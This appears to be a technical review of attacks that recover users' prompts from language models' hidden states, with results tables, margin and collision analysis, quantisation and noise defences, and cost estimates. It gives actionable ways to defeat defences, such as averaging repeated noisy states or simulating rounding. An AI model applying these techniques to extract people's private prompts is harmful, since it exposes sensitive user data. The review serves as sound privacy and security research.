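B is a d by d matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1, obtained from a singular value decomposition of the embedding table. The search adjusts Z, which holds d coefficients for each position. The arctangent keeps every coordinate of a proxy between −2.5 and 2.5.

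The results below are for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and the same 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens.

| Method | Layer | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax relaxation | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
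| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Recovery generally gets harder with depth, but token F1 is lower at layer 16 than at layer 24, where the search kept improving for about 10,000 more steps. Dong and colleagues found many fragments of Russian and Korean in the layer-16 results and couldn't remove them by lowering the learning rate.

They also ran output2text, a trained model that uses only a language model's outputs. Its token F1 on these prompts was 75.9, slightly higher than that of Token Basis Selection, which used the language model's weights and all the hidden states at layer 24. The hidden states determine the prompt exactly, so Token Basis Selection's errors come from its search.

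### Exploding gradients

Dong and colleagues attribute Embedding Recovery's failure at depth to exploding gradients. The gradient at the input is a product of the Jacobians of all the layers above it, so if each layer enlarges the gradient, it grows exponentially with depth. At layer 8, they measured gradient norms of about $10^{12}$. With Token Basis Selection, the gradients stayed close to the size they had at shallow layers.

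The exploding gradients don't contradict the finding of vanishing gradients, because the two groups measured different quantities. The gradient with respect to a proxy explodes, but the gradient with respect to the softmax scores vanishes because it is the proxy's gradient multiplied by very small weights. An attacker who removes the softmax avoids the vanishing gradients but still faces the exploding ones.

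It is less clear why Token Basis Selection helps. The arctangent is a better candidate than the two reasons Dong and colleagues give, since its slope falls as the coordinates grow, which damps the gradient. They point to the method's small search space of 4,096 numbers per token, compared with more than 120,000 for the softmax method on Llama-3, but Embedding Recovery also has 4,096. They also credit the small entries of the basis, but multiplying by B rotates a gradient without changing its length.

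The two methods also differ in their starting points, with Embedding Recovery starting at exactly zero and Token Basis Selection starting with all its coefficients at 1/d. Llama models normalise each vector by dividing it by its size, which greatly magnifies any change to a vector near zero. If every proxy is zero, every layer's output is zero too, and the magnification can build up from layer to layer. The starting point may therefore cause part of the explosion. Starting both methods from the same proxies could test this.

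Huge gradients also did less damage at layer 8 than the explanation suggests. Embedding Recovery had a higher token F1 at that layer than Token Basis Selection, but its exact-match rate was only 6.1% because it tended to insert a few nonsense tokens. In one prompt it turned the date "2/2/2017" into "två017". It failed at layer 16, with a token F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts.

### A prompt of 4,112 tokens

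Dong and colleagues also tested Token Basis Selection on long prompts, taking the 25 longest from each of two medical and two programming datasets. They attacked layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a low learning rate and cosine distance as the loss, token F1 was 97.9 and 96.7 on the medical datasets and 92.1 and 94.5 on the programming ones, but exact match was zero on all four.

The search recovered the longest prompt, a patient's 4,112-token account of an illness, with a token F1 of 86.88. That is a high score for a search over nearly 17 million numbers at once, but more than 500 tokens were still wrong or missing. The recovered text is easy to follow and gives the diagnosis and the course of events, but it contains stray foreign words and a garbled version of the drug's name.

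A shorter example of 384 tokens shows how such errors arise. The method recovered "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the embedding of "boyfriend" was closest to the proxy, while that of "friend" was third closest. Running the nearest few candidates through the model would probably have corrected the mistake, but Token Basis Selection never does this. Dong and colleagues suggest improving the method with a beam search, which would keep several partial recoveries instead of one.

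The penalty and the choice of basis matter most when the learning rate is too high. At a rate of 0.0005, the penalty raised token F1 on one programming dataset from 49.6 to 54.7, and a basis aligned with the main directions of the embedding table raised it to 80.7. At 0.0001, the method scored 76.2 without either change, and both changes lowered the score slightly.

Some models are much easier to invert than others. On the 50 longest programming prompts from each dataset, Token Basis Selection recovered 64% and 50% exactly from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Dong and colleagues suspect that the constant terms Qwen adds to its queries, keys and values make inversion easier, since Llama-3 has none. Those terms can't explain why exact match was only 12.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same architecture. Token F1 was 99.8 for the Coder model and 98.9 for the general-purpose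 one, and on long prompts a one-point difference is enough to change exact match greatly.

### Pulling each proxy towards a real token

Qu and colleagues designed their attack for systems in which volunteers each run part of a large model. They usually assume four participants, with the attacker running the last part, so for Llama-65B the attacker has to recover the prompt from the output of layer 60 of 80.

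They would like to keep each proxy close to the true token's embedding, but the attacker doesn't know the true token. They therefore penalise the distance to the nearest real token, which is never larger than the distance to the true one:

$$\min_{\hat w}\; \lVert H^{(l)}(\hat w)-\hat H\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{v\in V}\lVert \hat w_t - E_v\rVert_2^2$$

After each of 2,000 steps, they also clip every coordinate of the proxies to the range found in the embedding table. Their penalty, unlike Dong and colleagues', acts on each proxy separately. It can hold a proxy near a wrong token, because it is zero at every real embedding. When they varied λ, accuracy rose and then fell, which they attribute to the penalty dominating the early steps.

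In the second stage, the attack works from left to right. At each position it collects the ten tokens nearest to the proxy and the ten that a smaller language model, Llama-7B, ranks as most likely to come next. It appends each candidate to the tokens already chosen, runs the result through the target model, and selects the candidate whose hidden state is closest to the observed one.

On 150 airline reviews, this attack reached a token accuracy of 88.4%. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 22.8%, but it was Li and colleagues' text generator, which produces a similar sentence rather than the exact one. Replacing each stage with a simpler version gives a more useful comparison:

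| Search | Choice of token | Token accuracy | Names fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or clipping | Nearest embedding | 38.5% | 4% |
| With penalty and clipping | Nearest embedding | 54.9% | 19% |
| No penalty or clipping | Best of the candidates | 65.1% | 27% |
| With penalty and clipping | Best of the candidates | 88.4% | 66% |

Even the simplest version recovered 38.5% of tokens through 60 layers, while Embedding Recovery had nearly failed by layer 16 of a much smaller model. Depth alone therefore doesn't make a direct search fail, although the models, prompts and settings all differed.

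The second stage contributes more than the penalty. The true token was among the ten nearest to the proxy 69.4% of the time and among the ten likeliest 30.2% of the time, but it was on at least one of the two lists 89.5% of the time. The lists complement each other because words like "of" and punctuation marks are hard to identify by their embeddings but easy to predict from context. When the true token was on a list, the attack selected it 99.2% of the time, so nearly all errors came from tokens on neither list.

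The 99.2% also shows that one wrong token has little effect on whether the next choice is correct. At 88.4% token accuracy, almost every long review contains an error, so most choices follow a partly wrong prefix. The true token still usually gives the closest hidden state, even after 60 layers.

Accuracy depended only weakly on depth, falling from 92.0% after 20 layers to 88.4% after 60. It was 92.0% on medical records and 90.5% on court cases. In two published examples, errors were most frequent near the start, where the language model has little context. In one of them, an airline review, the attack garbled much of the opening sentence, turning the flight number "JP650" into "pp250". It also began the second sentence with "We" instead of "It", but recovered the rest. Słowikowski and Majewski saw the opposite pattern when they optimised ten-token prompts one position at a time. The first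 token converged fastest, and the median loss rose along the prompt.

### Why a perfect fit can give the wrong token

Qu and colleagues prove that their second stage would recover the whole prompt if it tried every token in the vocabulary at each position. The proof assumes that no wrong token reproduces the observed hidden state, which Nikolaou and colleagues later showed to be almost surely true. Qu and colleagues rejected the full search as too slow and limited it to about 20 candidates, so the guarantee no longer holds.

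The attack could keep the guarantee by searching the rest of the vocabulary whenever none of the 20 candidates passes a strict check. On the airline reviews, this would happen at about one position in ten. The attack would then be a token-by-token search like SipIt, with the joint optimisation determining the order in which it tries candidates.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) returns to a single-stage attack, called ActInv. It resembles Embedding Recovery but uses cosine distance and starts from the embeddings of random tokens. After 2,000 steps, it takes the nearest token at each position. Fan and Wang tested it on ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, using general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. Recall, the share of the original tokens that appear in the recovered text, ranged from 92.1% to 99.9%.

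Fan and Wang conclude that inversion is easier than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for the setting they study, where the user's device runs only a small first part of the model. The simplest version of Qu and colleagues' attack is nearly the same as Fan and Wang's, and it recovered 38.5% of tokens from the hidden states after 60 layers.

The claim that ActInv "inherits the exact recovery guarantees" of the injectivity theorem is wrong, because the theorem covers only token sequences, while ActInv searches over all vectors.

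A gradient search can reach zero loss and still lead to the wrong token. For example, suppose the function is $f(x)=x^3-x$ and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0.3 and 0.9. If the true token is 0.3, the observed value is −0.273. The proxy x ≈ 0.816 also gives −0.273, so the search can stop there, where the nearest token is 0.9. Computing $f(0.9)=-0.171$ reveals the error, but an attack that never checks its tokens would return 0.9.

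An attacker who knows the weights can verify a recovery by running the recovered text through the model once, although Dong and colleagues write that verification may be infeasible without the original prompt.

Searching a limited list of candidate tokens leaves errors even in a small model. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) tried to recover 32-token Wikipedia passages from the hidden states of GPT-2's sixth layer. They trained a linear decoder to estimate each token's embedding from its hidden state, took 32 candidates per position, and ran a beam search that kept the two partial recoveries whose hidden states best matched the originals. They recovered 94.2% of tokens correctly, but only 13.7% of passages exactly. At the third layer, the figures were 97.4% and 43.1%.

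These exact-match rates are close to the 15% and 43% that independent errors would produce. The errors are therefore spread thinly across the passages, with an average of about two wrong tokens per passage at layer 6.

### When the attacker doesn't know all the weights

Many users adapt an open model with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds an adapter, the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. In the systems that Qu and colleagues study, a participant knows the original model and its own adapters, but not the adapters in the layers before its own.

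The attack alternates between the two unknowns, the prompt and the missing adapters. It starts with the adapters at zero and recovers a first version of the prompt. It then holds that text fixed and adjusts the adapters by gradient descent to bring the hidden states closer to the observed ones. It recovers the prompt again with the new adapters, and repeats the cycle for five rounds.

Token accuracy on Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-65B, was 85.4%, three points below the result with known weights. It was 90.5% and 89.9% on two adapted 30-billion-parameter models. The share of names fully recovered from Guanaco fell to 59%.

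These results don't show how much the estimated adapters help, because the comparison lacks a run that leaves them at zero. Estimating them from one prompt is also badly underdetermined. A 100-token prompt gives about 800,000 observed numbers in Llama-65B, while even a small adapter on two matrices in each of 60 layers has more than 10 million parameters. The adapters can adjust to fit a wrong text, so a close match no longer proves that the recovered text is right.

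Politis and Pappas tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the weights of a lightly fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128 short passages and attacked it using either the original public weights or the fine-tuned ones. At layer 6, using the fine-tuned weights raised token accuracy only from 94.2% to 94.8%, though exact match rose from 13.7% to 20.2%. The public weights therefore worked nearly as well for recovering individual tokens, and most of the errors remained even with the fine-tuned weights.

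Inputs are harder to recover when the model has been changed more heavily. Dong and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know which model produced the hidden states but can submit text to it and observe the results. The attacker first trains a small network for each known model family to compress and reconstruct that family's hidden states. The network with the lowest reconstruction error on the unknown states identifies the family, which worked almost perfectly for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The attacker then fine-tunes the family's public model until its hidden states resemble the target's, and runs Token Basis Selection on this copy.

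The table below gives token F1 on mental-health questions for two models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct or closely related to it. Llama-3 scored 90.6 with the correct weights and the same settings.

| Weights used in the attack | Medical fine-tune of Llama-3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Public Llama-3 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| Copy fine-tuned to match the target | 43.4 | 30.8 |

The contrast with the 85.4% on Guanaco probably has two causes. First, the models differ from their public versions by different amounts. Second, the methods choose tokens differently. Token Basis Selection takes the nearest embedding, so a small shift in a proxy can change the answer. Qu and colleagues compare the candidates' hidden states. Inaccurate weights make all of these somewhat wrong, but the true token's can still be the closest.

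Dong and colleagues had more success without using the model's weights, by training T5, a translation model, to turn hidden states into text. On Llama-3.1, it recovered 61.4% of prompts exactly when they averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training data. Exact match fell to 13% on a dataset averaging 89 tokens and to zero on one averaging 177. T5 also transfers better to a different model. When trained on Llama-3.1 and applied to Llama-3, it reached a token F1 of 78.6 on the mental-health questions. Its errors are harder to notice because it writes fluent text and may omit whole sentences, whereas a failed gradient search produces obvious nonsense.

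## Numerical precision, quantisation and noise

The injectivity theorem rules out collisions in exact arithmetic, but it sets no minimum distance between hidden states, so two tokens could produce vectors too close for a computer to tell apart. The vectors an attacker obtains also contain errors from rounding, compression or noise added as a defence. Whether recovery stays exact depends on how these errors compare with the margin, the smallest distance between the hidden states of two candidate tokens after the same prefix.

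### How much error the check can absorb

Suppose the attacker observes $\hat h_t = F_\pi(s_t) + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the check accepts the true token and no other whenever

$$\lVert e_t\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon < \tfrac12\,\Delta_\pi .$$

The true token passes because its hidden state is exactly $\lVert e_t\rVert_2$ away from the observed one, which is within the tolerance. For any wrong token v, the triangle inequality gives

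$$\lVert F_\pi(v)-\hat h_t\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \lVert F_\pi(v)-F_\pi(s_t)\rVert_2-\lVert e_t\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \Delta_\pi-\varepsilon \;>\; \varepsilon,$$

so v fails. If the condition holds at every position, the attacker recovers the whole prompt by the same induction as in the error-free case. The short version of the theorem in the paper's main text requires only that the error be below half the margin. The tolerance matters too, because the true token fails the check if the tolerance is smaller than the error.

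Any error smaller than half the margin is safe. In the toy model with three tokens and an empty prefix, a gives (1, 0) and b gives (0, 2), which are 2.24 apart. An error of length 1.12 could move either vector to the midpoint (0.5, 1), and nobody could then tell which token it came from. Von Strauss proves that in any finite set of prompts, errors of half the smallest distance can merge two prompts, but smaller errors can't.

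The attacker doesn't know the margin in advance. Measuring it at one position would mean running every token in the vocabulary, which a good ordering is supposed to avoid. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or setting the tolerance from hidden states of known text at the same layer.

An attacker using a rising tolerance tests the whole vocabulary before raising it for the first time. If they keep the distances from that pass, they can take the nearest token, which is the right one whenever the error is below half the margin. Calibrating the tolerance on known text avoids the full pass, but the hidden states for that text should come from the target's system, because states computed on the attacker's own system contain only the attacker's rounding errors.

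### Looking for collisions

To see how far apart hidden states are in real models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They compared the last hidden states of all pairs, about 5 billion for each model. They counted a pair as a collision only if every coordinate agreed to within about one part in 100,000, and they found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

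| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families gave similar results. In GPT-2, the smallest distance rose quickly as prompts grew from very short to moderate length, then levelled off.

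The tiny distances at the first layer probably come from prompts that end in the same token. After one layer, a hidden state still depends mostly on its own token, so these prompts have similar final states. Two other tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. Among the 10,000 Wikipedia passages that ended in the "quick brown fox" sentence, the smallest first-layer distance was 0.046. Among translation exercises that differed only in their separator, such as a colon or an arrow, the smallest distance between separators was 0.694. However, the translation test had far fewer pairs, about 140,000, which also tends to make the minimum larger.

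This helps an attacker who works from left to right, because the candidates at a given position share a prefix and differ only in the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100 GPT-2 prompts with 1,000 continuations each, and the smallest distance between any two of a prompt's continuations averaged 1.85 at the first layer and 4.64 at the last. The smallest distance across the full vocabulary is lower, because there are about 2,500 times as many pairs.

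The closest pairs in the large sample matter even less to this attacker. For Llama and Mistral, each of these pairs consisted of two nearly identical pieces of Python code, one with a few extra newlines at the end. One such Llama pair was 1.274 apart at the last layer. An attacker with the hidden states of every position can tell such prompts apart by their length.

The test closest to what SipIt requires used the ten prompts whose hidden states were nearest to another prompt's. The researchers appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt and compared all the results, again without finding a collision. This measures the margin directly for ten prefixes. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that number fits only Gemma-3-1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives about 1.3 billion per prompt, or 13 billion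 for all ten. The test is also less severe than it sounds, because two prompts with nearby hidden states don't necessarily have continuations with nearby hidden states.

### What a sample can rule out

Finding no collision among 5 billion pairs shows that collisions are rare among ordinary prompts. If the pairs were independent, one could be 95% confident that fewer than one pair in 1.7 billion collides. The real bound is weaker because each prompt appears in about 100,000 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

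Even the stronger bound would allow many collisions. GPT-2 has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so if one pair in 1.7 billion collided, there would be around $10^{178}$ colliding pairs. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, which the theorem covers but the sample doesn't. The smallest distance found in a sample is also only an upper limit on the true minimum, and a larger sample could lower it.

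The recovery experiments provide more useful evidence. In their random-order search, Nikolaou and colleagues tested about 25,000 wrong tokens after the true prefix at each of 2,000 positions. None of these roughly 50 million candidates passed the check.

### Distance relative to size

Distances grow with depth partly because the hidden states get longer. If a layer doubled every hidden state, it would double the distances between them and the rounding errors too. Von Strauss therefore divides each distance by the average length of the hidden states at that layer. He tested Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on text from film reviews and the web. After this correction, the separation between prompts stayed roughly stable across layers. Deeper layers are therefore more robust to errors of a fixed size, but not clearly more robust to errors that grow with the hidden states.

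He measures separation by finding each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour, then reporting the value that only 1% of prompts fall below. This is less sensitive to a single odd pair than the strict minimum, but it can't guarantee that every prompt stays distinct.

He also estimates a co-Lipschitz constant, which relates the distance between hidden states to the number of positions where two prompts of equal length differ:

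$$\alpha = \min_{s\ne s'} \frac{\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert_2}{\text{number of positions where } s \text{ and } s' \text{ differ}}$$

For the dog and cat sentences, the ratio's denominator is 1. A low ratio means that many changes to the text move the hidden state only slightly. In practice, the reported figure is the 1st percentile of the ratio over 50,000 random pairs, not the minimum.

This value fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models, and von Strauss concludes that long prompts are closer to being indistinguishable. Most of the fall may come from the denominator, which grows from about 16 to about 500 because two random texts differ at nearly every position. Even if the distance between their hidden states stayed the same, the ratio would fall about thirtyfold. The relative distance between nearest neighbours was fairly stable over the same range of lengths,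 which fits this explanation. Random pairs almost never differ in just one token, so the measure gives little information about a token-by-token search.

To see whether training brings prompts closer together, he trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured the nearest-neighbour distance between hidden states at intervals. It stayed at about 20% of the average length of a hidden state, with no steady drift. This is reassuring, but it comes from one small model.

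### Quantised weights

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory or bandwidth. Quantising a model's weights affects recovery differently from quantising its hidden states. Quantising the weights produces a slightly different model, which still computes its hidden states at higher precision. An attacker who has the same quantised weights can reproduce those hidden states just as well as before, so recovery depends only on whether the new model still produces distinguishable hidden states for different candidate tokens.

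Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after quantising the weights of three models. They report these smallest distances at the last layer:

| Model | Original weights, main test | Original weights, quantisation test | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

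The first two columns should agree if they describe the same prompts, but they differ for every model, and the paper doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that they come from different samples of prompts. A copying error is also possible, since 1.274 appears for Mistral in one column and for Llama in the other. The newline pair at a distance of 1.274 came from Llama, which supports the second column. Using the lower value for each model is safest until someone repeats the measurement.

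The paper's claim that quantisation "more than doubles the minimum distance" is not quite right either. With 4-bit weights, the distance was 1.8 times the second-column value for Llama and 1.5 times for Mistral. The increase is hard to attribute to quantisation, because 4-bit rounding changes the weights more than 8-bit rounding does, yet the distances grew less with 4-bit weights.

SipIt recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from the hidden states of 4-bit versions of both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of the half-margin theorem, describing the hidden states as "corrupted by FP4 weight quantization". The experiment tests the theorem only if SipIt checked its candidates with the original weights. If it used the same 4-bit weights that produced the hidden states, the true token would match almost perfectly, with no quantisation error for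 SipIt to tolerate.

The paper doesn't state which weights the check used, but it mentions only quantised versions of the models in describing the experiment, so the check probably ran on those. The search also tried nearly the same share of the vocabulary as it did with the original weights, which would be surprising if every observed hidden state were slightly wrong. If so, the result shows that SipIt works on quantised models, which the injectivity theorem doesn't cover, but not how well it works when the attacker's weights differ from the target's.

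### Quantised hidden states

Quantising the hidden states themselves can destroy information. Von Strauss ran models in 16-bit arithmetic, stored the hidden states, and then rounded every coordinate to a multiple of a fixed step. With b bits and a largest coordinate of size R at that layer, the step is

$$\delta = \frac{2R}{2^b-1}.$$

There are 255 steps between −R and R at 8 bits, and 15 at 4 bits. Rounding moves each of the d coordinates by at most half a step, δ/2, and so moves the whole vector by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. By the half-margin argument, no two prompts' hidden states can round to the same vector if this is less than half the smallest distance m between them, that is, if $\delta < m/\sqrt d$. For Llama-3.1-8B, where $\sqrt d$ is 64, this guarantee requires R to be below about 2m at 8 bits and below about m/8 at 4 bits.

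He found no collisions before rounding or at 8 bits in any model. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deepest layers. Before rounding, pairs closer than 0.01 occurred only in the early layers, but at 4 bits they occurred throughout the model and became much more common in the final third.

Von Strauss's theory explains the 8-bit result better than the 4-bit one. Collisions are impossible when his condition holds and may or may not occur when it fails, yet he treats its failure as the point where collisions begin. The condition also requires the true smallest distance, and his 1% value can be larger than that.

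Von Strauss acknowledges that the rounding scheme was crude. A single very large coordinate sets the step for the whole layer. If R were 150, the 4-bit step would be 20, and every coordinate with magnitude below 10 would become zero. Separate steps for different coordinates would preserve more information.

An attacker who knows the rounding scheme can round each candidate's hidden state the same way before comparing it with the observed one. The true token then matches again, except at the rare coordinate on the boundary between two rounding steps. Recovery fails only where two candidates round to the same vector.

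### Differences between machines

Even without quantisation, the attacker's computer may not reproduce the target's hidden states to the last digit, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics cards split long sums into parts, and the split can vary with the card, the software and the number of prompts processed at once.

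Słowikowski and Majewski's exact recoveries from GPT-2 Small had a total mean squared error of about $10^{-11}$, which gives an idea of the size of such errors. For a vector of 768 numbers, this corresponds to a distance of less than 0.0001. The average smallest distance between GPT-2's continuations is 4.64, more than 40,000 times as large, so rounding errors would still be small by comparison even if the full vocabulary had much smaller margins. But Słowikowski and Majewski computed both sets of hidden states, so their figure doesn't include differences between two independent systems.

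Neither of the main studies of separation compared results across different kinds of hardware. Nikolaou and colleagues ran everything on one Nvidia A100. Von Strauss used AMD's MI300X and writes that the choice of hardware affects only speed and capacity, not the geometry he reports, but he didn't test this on other hardware.

The risk is greater with bfloat16, the 16-bit format he used, which many services also use. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so storing a number can change it by up to 0.4%. Rounding a finished hidden state once would therefore move it by at most 0.4% of its length, which is small compared with the 20% separation in von Strauss's GPT-2. But errors also build up from layer to layer, and two machines may round differently at every step, so a tolerance that works on the attacker's own machine could reject the true token. Taking the nearest candidate is more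 reliable, because the true token only has to be closer than the other candidates.

### Adding noise as a defence

A system can also add noise to the hidden states on purpose. Qu and colleagues repeated their attack on Llama-65B with each participant in the shared system adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate before passing the hidden states on. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced token accuracy only from 88.4% to 87.7%, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it to 79.5%.

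The half-margin theorem makes this look surprising. Llama-65B's hidden states have 8,192 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about 90. That is probably well above half the margin, but the theorem describes the worst case, where the whole error points towards the nearest wrong token. Random noise points in all directions, and only the part along the line from the true hidden state to a rival's can make the rival look closer. If the two are a distance D apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

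$$P(\text{rival is closer}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With D = 10 and σ = 1, the probability is about 3 in 10 million. Even if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were only that far away, the chance of choosing a wrong one would stay below 1%, although the noise is 18 times as long as half the distance.

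This works only for an attacker who compares candidates and picks the nearest, as Qu and colleagues do in their second stage. In the same example, the observed vector would typically be 90.5 away from the true token's hidden state and 91.1 away from the rival's. Both distances vary by about 0.7 from one draw of the noise to the next, so no fixed tolerance could reliably separate them. An attacker using SipIt would therefore have to replace its yes-or-no check with a comparison and run far more candidates per position. The formula also simplifies the real system, where noise from earlier participants passes through several layers before it reaches the attacker.

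The noise also makes the model's replies worse. Qu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here Llama-7B, predicts the generated text less well. At a standard deviation of 1, perplexity rose to 14.2, equivalent on average to choosing between about 14 equally likely tokens. They regard this as a severe loss of quality, yet the attack still recovered about four tokens in five. At that accuracy, it is very unlikely to recover a long prompt exactly, but a reader could still follow much of the text.

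Noise protects even less if the system sends the same hidden states repeatedly with fresh noise each time, as can happen when many requests begin with the same instructions. By averaging 100 copies, an attacker can reduce the standard deviation of independent noise from 1 to 0.1, a level at which the attack worked almost as well as without noise.

Qu and colleagues also had every participant round the hidden states before sending them. At 8 bits the attack remained accurate. At 4 bits its accuracy fell sharply, but perplexity rose to 28.3, so rounding degraded the replies more than the noise had. The fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that 4-bit rounding removed the prompt from the hidden states. In von Strauss's test on a smaller model, only 1,713 of roughly 5 billion possible pairs collided at 4 bits. If collisions are as rare in Llama-65B, accuracy fell mainly because the rounded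 hidden states no longer closely matched the attack's candidates. An attacker who simulated the rounding might then recover much of the lost accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences against their own attacks and likewise found that none fully prevented inversion. Inversion is hard to prevent because the rest of the model uses the same hidden states the attacker sees, so any distortion strong enough to hide the tokens also tends to spoil the output. Computing on encrypted numbers avoids this trade-off but is still too slow for large models. Qu and colleagues advise users of shared systems to keep sensitive information out of prompts and work only with participants they trust.

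## How running time grows with prompt length and model size

Nikolaou and colleagues call SipIt a linear-time algorithm because it needs at most T|V| checks for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, so doubling the prompt length doubles the maximum number of checks. Each check also takes longer with a larger model and, because of attention, with a longer prefix. In their tests, SipIt took about 1.4 seconds per token on GPT-2 Small and 55 seconds per token on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. At those rates, recovering 1,000 tokens would take about 23 minutes on GPT-2 Small and 15 hours on Llama.

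### The cost of one check

Let N be the number of weights in the first l layers, excluding the embedding table. N is about 85 million for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and 7 billion for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations.

Attention adds work that depends on the position. At each layer, the model compares the query at position t with t keys, which takes about 2td operations, and then averages t values, which takes another 2td. One check therefore costs about

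$$2N + 4ldt$$

operations, provided the attacker has stored the keys and values of the prefix. The prefix stays the same while the attacker tries candidates for position t, so one stored copy serves them all.

A gradient step runs the proxy forward through the same layers and then carries the error back to the input. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, because the attacker needs a gradient for the proxy but not for the weights. SipIt also ranks the vocabulary by distance from the proxy, which takes about 2|V|d operations plus the sort. The published algorithm sorts the whole vocabulary each time, although it uses only the nearest untried token.

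| Step | Operations | GPT-2 Small, t = 100 | Llama-3.1-8B, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one candidate | 2N + 4ldt | 174 million | 14 billion |
| Take one gradient step | 4N + 8ldt | 347 million | 28 billion |
| Rank the vocabulary | 2\|V\|d | 77 million | 1.1 billion |

SipIt runs all three steps for each candidate, so each one takes somewhat more than three times as long as in a random-order search. SipIt is still faster overall because it tries far fewer candidates.

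### When the total is linear in prompt length

Suppose SipIt tries an average of c candidates per position. Leaving out the ranking, the total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 3c\,(2N+4ldt) \;\approx\; 6cNT + 6cld\,T^2 .$$

The first term is linear in the prompt length, and the second, which comes from attention, is quadratic. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12d² weights, so N is about 12ld². The two parts of a single check are then equal at position t = 6d, and the two parts of the total are equal when the prompt has 12d tokens.

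For GPT-2 Small, the two parts of a check would be equal at position 6d, or 4,608, which is far beyond the model's limit of 1,024 tokens. Attention adds about 1% to the total for a 100-token prompt and 11% for a 1,024-token prompt, so running time grows almost linearly with prompt length. Llama-3.1-8B has slightly more weights per layer than the standard formula gives, so the two parts become equal a little later than 6d, near position 27,000. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so the quadratic term would dominate for a book but not for an ordinary message.

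These estimates assume that the attacker stores the prefix. Rerunning the whole prefix for every candidate takes about 2Nt operations per check at position t, instead of 2N. Excluding attention, which adds a cubic term, the checks for the whole prompt then take about cNT² operations instead of 2cNT. That is about T/2 times as many, or 10 times as many for a 20-token prompt and 500 times as many for a 1,000-token prompt.

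In their appendix, Nikolaou and colleagues distinguish the number of checks from the running time, which they say is O(T) if the vocabulary is fixed and the time to check and choose a candidate is bounded. Because of attention, each check takes longer as t grows, so the time per check is bounded only because every model has a maximum prompt length. "Linear time" is therefore exact for the maximum number of checks and a good approximation for the running time on short and medium prompts.

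Linear growth also requires the average number of candidates, c, to stay the same throughout the prompt. It may not, because Słowikowski and Majewski found that their continuous search converged more slowly at later positions. They used prompts of only ten tokens, so their results don't show whether the slowdown continues in longer prompts. If c kept growing with t, the total would grow faster than linearly even with a stored prefix.

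### Times for 20 and 100 tokens

SipIt's times on GPT-2 show no sign of such growth. Besides the 20-token prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues timed SipIt on 100-token prompts taken from WebText (GPT-2's training data) or Wikipedia (which isn't part of that data), or made of random tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly.

| Text | Prompts | Tokens each | Mean time | Reported spread | Time per token |
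|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sentences, 10% random tokens | 100 | 20 | 28 s | ± 36 s | 1.40 s |
| WebText | 50 | 100 | 146 s | ± 92 s | 1.46 s |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 100 | 129 s | ± 83 s | 1.29 s |
| Random tokens | 50 | 100 | 107 s | ± 39 s | 1.07 s |

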